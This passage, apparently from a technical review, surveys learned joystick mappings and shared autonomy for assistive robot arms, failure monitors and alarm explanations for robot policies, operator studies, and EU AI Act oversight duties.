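### Learning each user's mapping from a few answers

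*Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control* (Li, Losey and colleagues, 2020) leaves the decoder unchanged and puts a small network $f$ for each user in front of it. This network converts the joystick input $u$ and the robot's state $s$ into the decoder's input, $z=f(u,s)$. The robot moves from state $s$ to state $s^*$, and the user indicates which joystick input $u$ should have caused that movement. Training adjusts $f$ so that $u$ would take the robot from $s$ to a state close to $s^*$.

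Nobody wants to answer hundreds of these questions, so Li and colleagues add three assumptions about what people expect of any control. Let $T(u,s)$ be the state that follows when the user applies $u$ in state $s$, let $\Psi(s)$ be the position and orientation of the hand, and let $\Delta(u,s)=\Psi(T(u,s))-\Psi(s)$ be the resulting change. The assumptions become three penalties:

$$L_{\text{prop}}=\|\Delta(\alpha u,s)-\alpha\,\Delta(u,s)\|^2$$

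$$L_{\text{rev}}=\|\Psi\big(T(-u,\,T(u,s))\big)-\Psi(s)\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{con}}=e^{-\gamma\|s_1-s_2\|}\,\|\Delta(u,s_1)-\Delta(u,s_2)\|^2$$

The first penalty makes control *proportional*, so that half a push produces half the movement. The second makes it *reversible*, so that the opposite push brings the hand back. The third makes it *consistent* between states, and the exponential gives most weight to states that are close together. The software can compute all three without asking the user anything, so it can evaluate them at any number of states.

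In the cup example, suppose the robot moves its hand 5 cm to the left in one second, and the user answers with half a push to the left, $u=(-0.5,0)$. The network must turn this into $z=(0.5,0)$. Proportionality then implies that a full push to the left moves the hand 10 cm to the left, and since $\alpha$ can be negative, half a push to the right moves it 5 cm to the right. Consistency extends this to nearby positions. One answer therefore corrects the reversed axis for the whole reach, and a second can determine how forward and backward pushes move the hand. No assumption determines what a diagonal push should do, so further answers are still useful.

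The assumptions have limits. Reversing the joystick returns the hand to its earlier position, but it doesn't return water that has left the cup. Requiring consistency is also a problem when a control should change its meaning suddenly, as it should here when the gripper closes on the cup.

Losey, Jeon and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who answered ten questions. Adding any one of the assumptions made the mapping about twice as good as using the answers alone. With all three, it came close to a mapping learned from 1,000 answers.

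### Combining the joystick with help from the robot

Latent actions reproduce every tremor and slip of the user's hand. Many assistive robots therefore use *shared autonomy*, in which the robot estimates the person's goal and adds its own movement towards it. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, combine the two:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,\phi(z,s,b)+\alpha\sum_{g}b(g)\,(g-s)$$

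Here $b(g)$ is the probability the robot assigns to goal $g$, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of the control. The decoder also receives $b$, so the effect of a joystick axis changes as the robot becomes more certain of the goal. An axis that moves the fork between plates while the goal is unclear adjusts the fork's angle once the tofu is clearly the goal.

This can trap a user who changes their mind. Suppose cup A is at 0 cm on a line, cup B is at 40 cm, control is shared equally, and the robot gives A a probability of 0.95. Its help pulls the hand towards $0.95\times0+0.05\times40=2$ cm. If a full push towards B counts for 5 in the same units and the hand is at position $s$, the two contributions cancel where $5+(2-s)=0$, so the hand stops 7 cm from the wrong cup. The push should also lower the probability of A, which would release the hand. But by then the decoder may have switched the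 joystick to fine adjustments, so that no push moves the hand towards B. Simulated users who changed cups late got stuck this way. Jeon and colleagues added a training term that rewards the decoder for keeping movements towards every goal available, and with it the simulated users could switch.

### What happened when people used these controls

Losey, Jeon and colleagues report four studies in which people without disabilities controlled a real seven-joint arm.

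| Task | People | Comparison | Result for the learned controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a fork over one of three marshmallows | 10 | Earlier recordings of 24 people using modes and robot help | Right marshmallow in 44 of 50 trials; less time and joystick input |
| Make a mock apple pie | 11 | Direct control with two joysticks and a mode button | Less time and joystick input; no clear preference |
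| Cut tofu and assemble a dessert | 10 | Direct control, with and without robot help | Fastest when combined with robot help |
| Avoid an obstacle, pour, fetch and pour | 10 | No personal mapping, or one learned from answers alone | Best with answers and all three assumptions |

The marshmallow study is the weakest of the four studies because it compared new participants with recordings of other people, and its significance tests counted every trial as a separate observation. In the other three, each participant tried all the versions. The cooks found the learned controls easier and the arm's movements more natural, but they did not prefer the system overall. They controlled the arm without robot help or a personal mapping.

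The fourth study tested the personal mapping. With all three assumptions, participants finished sooner, took shorter paths and spent less time undoing their own movements. They also rated this version higher on every survey question. A mapping learned from answers alone could hinder participants. In the obstacle task, some got stuck because no joystick direction moved the hand where they wanted it to go. Without a personal mapping, people mostly pushed the joystick straight up, down, left or right, but with the full method they used its whole range.

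Two men with disabilities, aged 28 and 42, took part in a separate case study. Both need help eating, and they had three and two years of experience with assistive arms. Because of the pandemic, they steered the laboratory's robot from home with an on-screen joystick and two live video views. They compared latent actions plus robot help with a version of the direct control they normally use. The dessert took each of them more than five minutes with direct control and less than two with latent actions plus robot help. One was unsure at first what the joystick directions meant but found them intuitive after a minute or two.

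The researchers left the personal mapping out of this case study for lack of time, so the evidence that it helps comes only from people without disabilities, who may have less trouble adapting to an awkward control. The case study also can't separate the effect of the latent actions from the effect of the robot's help.

### Noticing that the person wants something else

The robot's help does harm when the person wants something the robot has no feature for. Bobu's 2023 thesis describes a way to detect this. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the values of the robot's features for a movement $x$, and let $\theta$ be a list of weights, scaled to length 1, that expresses what a person might care about. The robot assumes that the person produces $x$ with probability

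$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}}{\int e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x')}\,dx'}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, all movements are equally likely, and if it is large, the person almost always chooses one of the best movements for those weights. Most earlier methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu estimates it together with $\theta$ and treats it as a measure of confidence. If only low values of $\beta$ are plausible for every $\theta$, no combination of the known features explains what the person did.

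Twelve people tested this by guiding a real robot arm holding a cup. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 movements gave high confidence in the right weights. The robot had no feature for distance to a person's body, and when participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, confidence was low for all weights. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot attributed these to the laptop feature with high confidence.

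In a second study, 12 people pushed a moving robot arm to correct its path. One version of the robot estimated its confidence, $\beta$, and learned less from pushes that its features could not explain. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, this version got significantly closer to the intended behaviour than a version with a fixed $\beta$ ($p=0.001$). The two versions did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature.

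Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the idea to teleoperation. Their robot has a list of known intents, such as reaching a particular place, instead of features it can combine freely. Each intent has a cost $C$, which is lowest for the best movement. After $t$ time steps, the confidence in an intent is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{t\,k}{2\big(\lambda+C(\xi_{0\to t})+C(\xi^*_{t\to T})-C(\xi^*_{0\to T})\big)}$$

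where $k$ is the number of dimensions in an action and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The three costs belong to the path so far, the best way to finish from there, and the best complete path from the start. Together they give the extra cost of what the person has done. The person's share of control is $\min(1,1/\hat\beta)$ for the most likely intent, and the robot supplies the rest.

For example, suppose the cost is the distance travelled in centimetres, with $k=3$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=10$. Goal A is 40 cm from the start, and the user has moved the hand 20 cm. If 22 cm remain, the extra cost is 2, so $\hat\beta=30/(2\times3)=5$ and the user keeps 20% of the control. If 39 cm remain, the extra cost is 19, so $\hat\beta=30/(2\times20)=0.75$ and the user keeps full control.

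A robot that compared the known goals only with each other would miss this. Suppose goal B, the only other known goal, has an extra cost of 29 in the second case. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, goal A is about $e^{29-19}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely as B, so the robot would assign A a probability above 99.99%. It would then pull the hand toward A, even though neither goal fits.

Eleven people from a university tried the confidence-based method on a simulated seven-joint arm, which they controlled with a keyboard. When they moved the arm to a known goal, the method reduced their effort and error compared with no help, and did about as well as a standard method that helps more as the hand nears the predicted goal. When they moved to an unknown goal or tried to pour, the standard method pulled the arm towards the wrong place. The confidence-based method had significantly lower error ($p=0.005$)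 and required less effort ($p=0.0005$) on these tasks, mostly because it interfered less.

Participants still rated all the methods poorly on the unknown tasks until the robot had learned the new intents from five demonstrations of each. After that, both tasks took less effort than without help. Asking a person to trace a missing feature serves the same purpose as these demonstrations.

An operator who moves very erratically toward a known goal can look like someone doing a new task. A user with a tremor might therefore lose the robot's help on tasks it has already learned. A less selective safeguard against unwanted help is to cap the robot's share of control so that the person can always override it. *SARI* (2022) caps the robot's confidence at 0.6 for this reason.

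Confidence estimates may fail to detect an unfamiliar task when the operator uses latent actions. The keyboard in Zurek and colleagues' study could move the hand in any direction, so an unfamiliar intention produced an unfamiliar path. A joystick that controls latent actions may offer only movements resembling the demonstrations. If nobody demonstrated stirring, an operator who tries to stir may produce something like a pouring movement, which the robot can match to a task it knows. Losey, Jeon and colleagues recommend returning to conventional control for unfamiliar tasks and using the recordings to retrain the decoder. With a learned joystick, the operator probably has to decide when to switch.

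### Newer latent actions and controls with names

Researchers now also use latent actions to train robot policies, which need no human operator. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compared latent actions of different sizes and found that 32 numbers gave the best overall compromise for robots with one or two arms. On one set of single-arm tasks with added disturbances, eight numbers did slightly better, succeeding 52.6% of the time against 51.6%. A joystick supplies only two numbers, so a developer who wanted to let people steer through these latent actions would have to compress them again or choose two, and would then face the same questions about what each axis means.

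Other recent systems use joystick controls that are easier to describe in words. In *LAMS* (2025), a large language model chooses which of the arm's standard movement directions each direction of a two-axis joystick controls at a given moment. The arm's speed is proportional to the push. This replaces manual mode switching, and an interface could show on the screen what each control does. However, the user loses the advantage of latent actions, which let one push produce a coordinated movement such as a scoop. The language model can still reassign an axis during the task, so the user has to notice when it does.

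*Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) examines a method that learns a tube-shaped region around the path of a task from just two demonstrations. The joystick moves the hand within a cross-section of the tube. Where the tube bends, the cross-section turns with it, so the robot responds inconsistently to the same push. You can see where this will happen from the tube's shape, which is much harder with a neural decoder.

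Users of latent actions have had simpler aids. The cooks in the apple-pie study had a sheet that labelled the joystick's directions, though a printed label becomes wrong as soon as the meaning of the axis changes. Participants in several studies could practise for up to five minutes. People also see some of the movements the robot has learned when they answer the questions used for the personal mapping.

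The software could instead calculate what each joystick push would do in the current state and draw the results as arrows over the camera image. Li and colleagues plot such movements to show how their mapping improves during training. Operators would see a reversed axis before touching the joystick, and could see the arrows change when the gripper closes on the cup. None of these studies measured whether such a display helps, and a trial would need to check whether it distracts the operator from the arm.

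## Supervising a running robot through named features

An operator who knows the reason for an alarm may know what to do as well as which robot to look at. Suppose a robot has to put a lid on a pot and its monitor raises an alarm. If the hand never gripped the lid, the operator should guide it back to the lid. If the hand is holding the lid beside the pot, only the last movement needs correcting. An operator standing next to the robot can usually see which has happened, but one supervising several robots through small video windows may not, especially if the arm blocks the view.

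### How MIND turns features into an alarm

MIND, the system that names features by a fixed rule, also uses the named features to raise and explain alarms. At every step, Ahmed and colleagues record five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on, the shares of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how often it switched on or off during the last 16. If a robot hovers over a bowl without grasping it, "bowl grasped" may have been off for 64 frames while "arm moves down next" keeps switching on and off.

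Together these numbers form a long vector $z_t$, from which the monitor calculates a score:

$$s_t=w\cdot z_t+w_0$$

The weights $w$ come from logistic regression on recorded episodes. It treats frames from successful episodes as normal behaviour, and frames from a failed episode as failure only from the moment it went wrong. The software sets that moment at the last time the robot dropped the object, or at the step by which 90% of successful episodes had reached a stage that the failed one never reached, whichever came earlier. The alarm goes off only when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the successful training episodes would trigger the alarm.

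Because the score is a sum, the monitor can split its distance from the average score in successful episodes, $\bar s$, into one term for each number in the record:

$$s_t-\bar s=\sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j}-\bar z_j)$$

Here is a made-up example with only three numbers.

| Number in the record | Weight | Average in successful episodes | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bowl grasped", share of last 16 frames | −4 | 0.50 | 0 | +2.0 |
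| "Gripper closes next", share of last 16 frames | 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.2 |
| "Arm moves down next", switching rate | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.6 |

The score is 3.8 above its average. If the average is −3, the score is now 0.8, and the alarm goes off if it stays above the threshold of 0.5 for three frames. The missing grasp raises the score most, followed by repeated decisions to close the gripper.

A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns the record into a short note for the operator. Its instructions allow it to describe only what the policy represented. If no feature for a grasp came on, the model may write that the policy did not represent a grasp, but not that the gripper is empty. This restriction is sensible because a named feature can be off in most of the frames where its category applies.

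### Alarms in simulation and on a real arm

Researchers usually evaluate failure detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that the detector scores a failed episode higher than a successful one (0.5 is chance). In simulation with π0.5, MIND's named features reached 0.991 on 77 failures and 88 successes. A monitor that used the full activations reached 0.988, too close to distinguish given the uncertainty in both figures.

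The named features gave false alarms on 3% of successful episodes instead of 6%, a difference of only two or three episodes out of 88. They also caught 99% of failures instead of 95%, typically 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. However, the score of 0.991 came from a tree-based model, not from the weighted sum, so the exact split into reasons doesn't apply to it.

The lower false alarm rate, if real, would matter a great deal to an operator because most of a useful robot's attempts succeed. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts. At these rates, the named features would give about 50 correct alarms and 29 false ones, while the full activations would give 48 correct and 57 false.

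On OpenVLA, the weighted sum did about as well as the full activations, with AUROCs of 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92 on three suites. Ahmed and colleagues also checked that the monitor was not only detecting that failed attempts take longer. They tested a rule that raised an alarm when an attempt outlasted 95% of successful ones. That rule raised its alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor using named features took 10 to 28 steps.

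The results on the physical arm were much weaker. The named features reached 0.70 on the pot-and-stove task and 0.60 on the cup-stacking task, and neither result was clearly better than chance. The full activations did no better. The best of several alternative monitors reached 0.84 and 0.70, but picking the best of several after the fact makes the result look better than it is. On the stove task, that monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm on 1 of 8 successes.

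The researchers attribute the drop to how the failures were recorded. An operator stopped the real arm about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure. In OpenVLA's simulated failures, the figure was 64 to 66%. The small number of attempts seems to matter less, because monitors trained on equally few simulated episodes still reached 0.86 to 1.00. Stopping the arm quickly therefore leaves few failure frames for training the monitor, and little time for it to detect a failure before the operator steps in.

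### A correct alarm with the wrong reason

Ahmed and colleagues compared the notes with the failures seen in the simulator. For OpenVLA, the notes were right about the kind of failure in 15 of 48 cases. The suite with perfect detection had the worst result, 2 of 19. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 of 48 right. The language model's prompt included the rule's answer, and the model kept that answer in 41 of the 48 cases, so it added little to the rule.

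The record often lacks the information needed to tell one kind of failure from another. Suppose the gripper misses the bowl in ten failures, closes too early in ten and pushes the bowl away in ten. If "bowl grasped" stays off in all 30 and comes on in every success, the feature detects failure perfectly. But it can't show which of the three things happened, so a guess would be right a third of the time. The language model is probably not the main problem, because 85 to 89% of its answers about events such as grasping and placing matched the record.

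The weights can be misleading too. Suppose "bowl grasped" and "bowl lifted" are on in exactly the same frames of the training data. Weights of −4 and 0, −2 and −2, or 0 and −4 then give the same score in all those frames, so the three monitors detect failures equally well. But the first attributes an alarm to the grasp, the second to both equally, and the third to the lift. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted their monitor on resampled data, the top reason for an alarm usually stayed among the top three. This shows that the ranking is fairly stable, but a ranking can also be stable because the fitting method makes the same arbitrary choice every time.

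Some of the evidence for an alarm may not translate into a useful reason. In one failed attempt with the black bowl, 32% of the evidence came from inactive features that are active in every ordinary frame. Another 30% came from the decision to close the gripper. The note mentioned the repeated closing, but an operator could not have done much with the evidence from the inactive features.

On the physical robot, the notes identified 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could score. The errors were mostly notes saying that the hand had failed to place the lid when it had never grasped it, because features for holding the lid came on briefly even when the hand missed. These two failures call for different help from the operator.

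### Detectors that give less of a reason

Other recent detectors give the operator less information but are often simpler. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, read a single named quantity from π0.5's activations, the share of the task that remains. They train a linear probe on successful demonstrations, where the correct value at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps is $1-t/T$. While the robot runs, the score is the difference between the probe's reading $\hat\zeta$ and the value expected from the average length $\mu$ of a successful episode:

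$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If successful episodes take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. A reading of 0.60 gives a score of 0.35, which an operator can understand as "well behind schedule", but the score doesn't explain the delay.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this probe and eleven other monitors on the same episodes. SAFE learns from the activations of both successful and failed runs. FAIL-Detect, in the version shown here, estimates how common an activation is among successful runs. The version of FIPER in the table samples several action plans and measures how much they vary. Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, estimates progress from video.

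| Monitor | Needs failed runs | Simulation | Simulation, unfamiliar tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.92 | – | 0.70 |
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| FAIL-Detect | No | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| FIPER | No | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

(The simulation columns give the AUROC for whole episodes. The last column is the plain mean over six tasks of the AUROC for single frames. Bhardwaj and colleagues average the real-arm results differently and put the progress probe first, at 0.78.)

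The probe did well for such a simple method, and it generalised to tasks it had not been trained on. But its score rises with time even if its reading never changes, so a plain timer would catch some of the same failures. None of the twelve monitors was a timer. On one real task, pouring coffee beans without spilling, the probe scored 0.26, far worse than chance. A few spilled beans take up little of the camera image and may hardly affect the activations.

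Much of the signal behind these alarms seems to come from what the cameras show, and less from the policy's plans. PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, had no training on robot actions. A probe on it still reached 0.88 in simulation, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in the same test.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two alarms that need no failed runs. One measures how far the last layer's activation $f$ is from its average $\mu$ in the training data:

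$$D=(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary, so a deviation counts more in directions where they usually vary little. The other alarm compares consecutive plans. These overlap because a policy typically plans many movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. If the overlapping parts repeatedly give different hand positions, something is probably going wrong.

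With π0.5, the alarm that compares plans worked better for handling blocks, and the alarm that detects unusual activations worked slightly better for a long task with a drawer. An interface could show which alarm went off with a label such as "the plan keeps changing" or "unfamiliar situation". These reasons are rough, but they describe what the detector measured, so they are less likely to mislead than a detailed diagnosis that is usually wrong.

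### Whether the alarm leaves time to act

An early alarm is useful only if somebody can still save the attempt. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore estimated a *point of no return* for each of OpenVLA's failed attempts at ten long tasks. They restored the simulator to saved moments of the attempt and let the policy continue several times from each. The point of no return is the earliest saved moment from which the policy's estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%.

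They then trained a simple classifier to predict failure from sparse autoencoder features. Over all frames, the features predicted failure about as well as the raw activations (0.81 and 0.80). Before the point of no return, the features scored 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The table shows the effect of raising the predicted probability of failure needed to trigger the alarm.

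| Probability required | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

At the middle setting, a robot that fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts would trigger about 28 timely alarms and 238 false ones, and few operators would keep paying attention. OpenVLA failed in almost half of the attempts used for these estimates, so the rates might differ for a more reliable policy. The point of no return is also defined for a policy that continues on its own. A person with a joystick might still rescue the attempt after that point, or might need more time than the policy would.

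Rogers and colleagues also looked for features that accompany failure. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, typically with the arm almost still near its target. A vision-language model described what happened as such features became active, and the researchers tested the descriptions on new clips. The descriptions predicted a feature's activity with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions assigned to the wrong features. One description scored 0.42, which is worse than chance (0.5) and could mislead an operator.

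### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

Even a correct reason helps only if the operator makes better decisions with it. Many studies instead ask people whether they trust the robot. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. One part of its software planned the sequence of actions, such as push, twist and pull, and another chose actions based on the forces on the gripper. The robot worked best when it combined the two.

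The researchers divided 150 people into five groups, and everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once. One group saw only the video. Each of the other four also saw either the planned actions, the forces, both, or a written summary at the end. Everyone then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle and predicted its next actions in a new attempt with no explanation on screen.

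| Explanation | Trust, compared with video only | Prediction, compared with video only |
|---|---|---|
| Planned actions | Higher | Better |
| Forces | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Planned actions and forces | Higher | Better |
| Written summary | No clear difference | Better |

The forces mattered a great deal to the robot's performance, especially with a cap that it had to pinch, but showing them to people did not raise their trust. The information a robot needs most is therefore not necessarily what makes people trust it. However, the combination of plan and forces ranked first for both performance and trust.

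The written summary helped people predict what the robot would do without raising their trust in it, so a monitor designer who surveyed only trust would have missed this benefit. Higher trust is not clearly a benefit here, because all the groups watched the same robot, which was no better at opening bottles for those who saw the plan.

Bets can measure reliance more directly than ratings. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot failing and then bet on either its next attempt or a fair coin, with $2 of their pay at stake. Once the robot succeeded again, they saw it as reliable again, whatever kind of failure had come before. A similar bet could test whether an explanation helps people decide correctly when to rely on a robot.

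An explanation also has to use words the way its reader does. In *Generating Human-Understandable Descriptions of Novel Objects for Verbal Interactions with Edge-Based Robots*, Schneider, Krause and colleagues at Tufts University had a robot describe unfamiliar objects as arrangements of simple shapes, such as "a long rod with a disk at the bottom". A hundred people read these descriptions and picked the matching object from four pictures 88% of the time. Another 50 people read descriptions by GPT-4o, which was not allowed to name the objects, and were right 79.75% of the time. Simple drawings generated from the robot's representation did best, at 97%.

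Some mistakes seem to have come from differences in how people use words. For example, the robot called the handle of a toy drill a "rod", which may not have been what readers expected. The robot can compare its reconstruction of an object with the depth measurements and give no description if they differ too much. MIND's notes could use a similar option, since a monitor can be confident that something is wrong without knowing what. The Tufts study tested whether people could identify objects, though, not whether they could supervise a robot better.

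### Studies that measure decisions

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested a task closer to an operator's job. They showed non-experts a simulated robot that stopped while fetching things in a kitchen, and asked what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Some people received no explanation. Others learned only which action had failed, such as "could not find the object". The best explanations also gave the cause, such as something blocking the view of the object, and the last action the robot had completed. In a second study, automatically generated explanations worked as well as handwritten ones, even in an office the software had not seen.

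This is good evidence that a reason can help people choose a remedy, and it shows that the reason should explain what caused the failure. A list of active features is closer to "could not find the object" than to "the object is hidden", because it describes the policy's state without explaining how it arose. Ordinary users could also understand the failures in this study, and the robot waited while people thought about them.

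In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured how well people corrected a real robot arm that carried a mug past a laptop and a person. Twelve people gave demonstrations under three conditions. The robot asked for help without comment, showed its current path before asking, or named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. The robot's learning improved only when it named the feature.

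Most of this benefit seems to have come from how the robot used the answers. When it had named a feature, it assumed people were attending to that feature and gave their demonstrations more weight as evidence about it. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload either, and five people preferred hearing the name while five preferred seeing the path. People did report concentrating on the named feature, whereas after watching the path they often misjudged which feature was the problem.

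The robot in this study always named the right feature, by design. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to work out a problem from the video, but only 2 seconds to act on a reason from the monitor. If the reason is wrong, the operator loses another 4 seconds undoing the mistake and then has to study the video after all. With a probability $p$ that the reason is right, acting on it takes on average

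$$2+(1-p)\times(4+8)\ \text{seconds}$$

This is less than 8 seconds only if $p$ is above one half. At MIND's rate for OpenVLA, 15 in 48, it comes to 10.3 seconds, so the operator would do better to ignore the reason and look at the video. If a wrong action could break something, the reason would have to be right far more often.

When a supervisor intervenes depends on their experience as well as the alarm. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself. An alarm might reassure novices who would otherwise interrupt too soon, or it might make them interrupt even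 more often.

Ahmed and colleagues have not tested their notes on operators. A suitable trial would give some operators only an alarm, others an alarm with the monitor's reason, and others an alarm with a reason known to be correct. It would count rescued attempts, unnecessary interventions and harmful ones. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the monitor's reasons help, and the third would show how much more operators could gain if the reasons were always correct.

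### Questions from driverless cars

Remote assistance for driverless cars already relies on everyday categories. *Fleet Response* (2024), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes how a car in an unusual situation can send a person a question, such as which lane a confusing row of traffic cones is meant to close. The person can see live images from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and can replay what just happened. The car uses the answer as additional information and stays in control of the driving.

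The car's question is easier to check than a note about a policy's features. It is about cones and lanes, which the person can see, so a wrong assumption by the software may be obvious. But the person can't check how the car will use the answer or whether it should have asked about something else. And if the software doesn't register any uncertainty, the person won't receive a question.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how serious that last problem can be, although the car had a safety operator on board instead of a remote assistant. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time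 the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

The operator was looking at her phone, and the car's first audible alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to check the road. The changing categories were a sign of trouble, and a monitor that counted such changes, as MIND does for its features, might have warned her earlier. Nobody knows how many false alarms it would have raised on ordinary drives.

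### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

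The Act doesn't require a robot to have named features or to explain each alarm. A stop button and a clear video image may do more for oversight than a list of features. But a provider that offers explanations has to consider both the last two duties, because a fluent note with the wrong reason could lead an operator to misread the situation and rely on the machine too much. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's accuracy and help users interpret its output. For a monitor like MIND, it would make sense to give separate error rates for the alarms and the reasons given for them. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

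Article 14 applies only to robots with high-risk AI. Under the 2024 text, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside conformity assessment. Other systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in managing workers. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems classed by their use, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus amendments, postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Developers should check the current consolidated text for the dates and whether it covers their robot.

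## What to do with a feature that no human category fits

Suppose a robot carries boxes around a warehouse. When its developers clamp one of its features on, the robot slows to half speed, but no name they have tried fits the feature. They can describe the feature as a combination of known categories, split it into parts, coin a word for it and teach the word to the operators, keep the feature as an unnamed alarm, or retrain the robot to do without it.

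### A feature for total light

The feature responds to the total light reaching the robot's camera. Suppose each light source adds 300 lux, a unit of illumination, and the feature activates at 600 lux or more.

| Sources giving light | Combinations | Total light | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 lux | Off |
| Any one | 3 | 300 lux | Off |
| Any two | 3 | 600 lux | On |
| All three | 1 | 900 lux | On |

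If all eight combinations are equally common, the door is open in three of the four where the feature fires. The name "loading door open" therefore has a precision of 0.75, below the 0.9 that MIND's naming rule requires. The names "lamps on" and "sun on the skylights" are no more precise.

People can't reliably apply "bright", which seems the obvious name, because their eyes adapt. A light level of 600 lux looks dim to someone who has just come in from the sun and bright to someone leaving a dark storeroom. The dark wall in Thrun's corridor was hard to see for a similar reason.

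### Combining and splitting known categories

The description "at least two of the three sources are giving light" fits the feature perfectly, and anyone in the warehouse can check it. But it stops working if a forklift's headlights add 300 lux. Combining categories also makes it easier to find a description that fits by luck. Twenty categories give 380 ways to join two of them with "and" or "or", so testing on new episodes is even more important for a combined name than for a simple one.

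Cancer research provides an example of such a description. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained to predict patients' survival from microscope images of their tumours. Known categories, such as the tumour's stage and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in the system's scores. The researchers then used a separate image-similarity network to sort small patches of the images into 200 groups, which together explained 73–80%. The group most strongly linked to high risk, which they called the *tumor adipose feature*, showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat, a description made entirely of things pathologists already knew.

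Other pathologists had independently defined a narrower category, in which tumour cells touch the fat directly. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked 175 patches from the machine's group and found direct contact in 117. All 25 of the patches closest to the group's centre showed it, but only 92 of the other 150 did. Anyone naming the group from its most typical patches would have chosen too narrow a category.

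The distinction may matter to patients. Among 138 tumours without direct contact, about 45 had the machine's feature, and it was not linked to worse outcomes. This suggests that direct contact accounts for the risk, although a moderate effect could easily be missed in so few cases. Splitting a feature can therefore show which part matters, but some features cannot be split cleanly. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* warns that a group found by a machine may be so varied that no precise definition fits all of it.

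In the warehouse, a sensor on the door would let the monitor distinguish "bright, door open" from "bright, door closed". If forklifts come in through the door, slowing down makes sense only when it is open. The operator can use this distinction, but the policy still has one feature that slows the robot in both cases. A larger sparse autoencoder might separate the two cases, or it might produce memorised features that each respond to a single aisle.

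### Evidence that people can learn a machine's category

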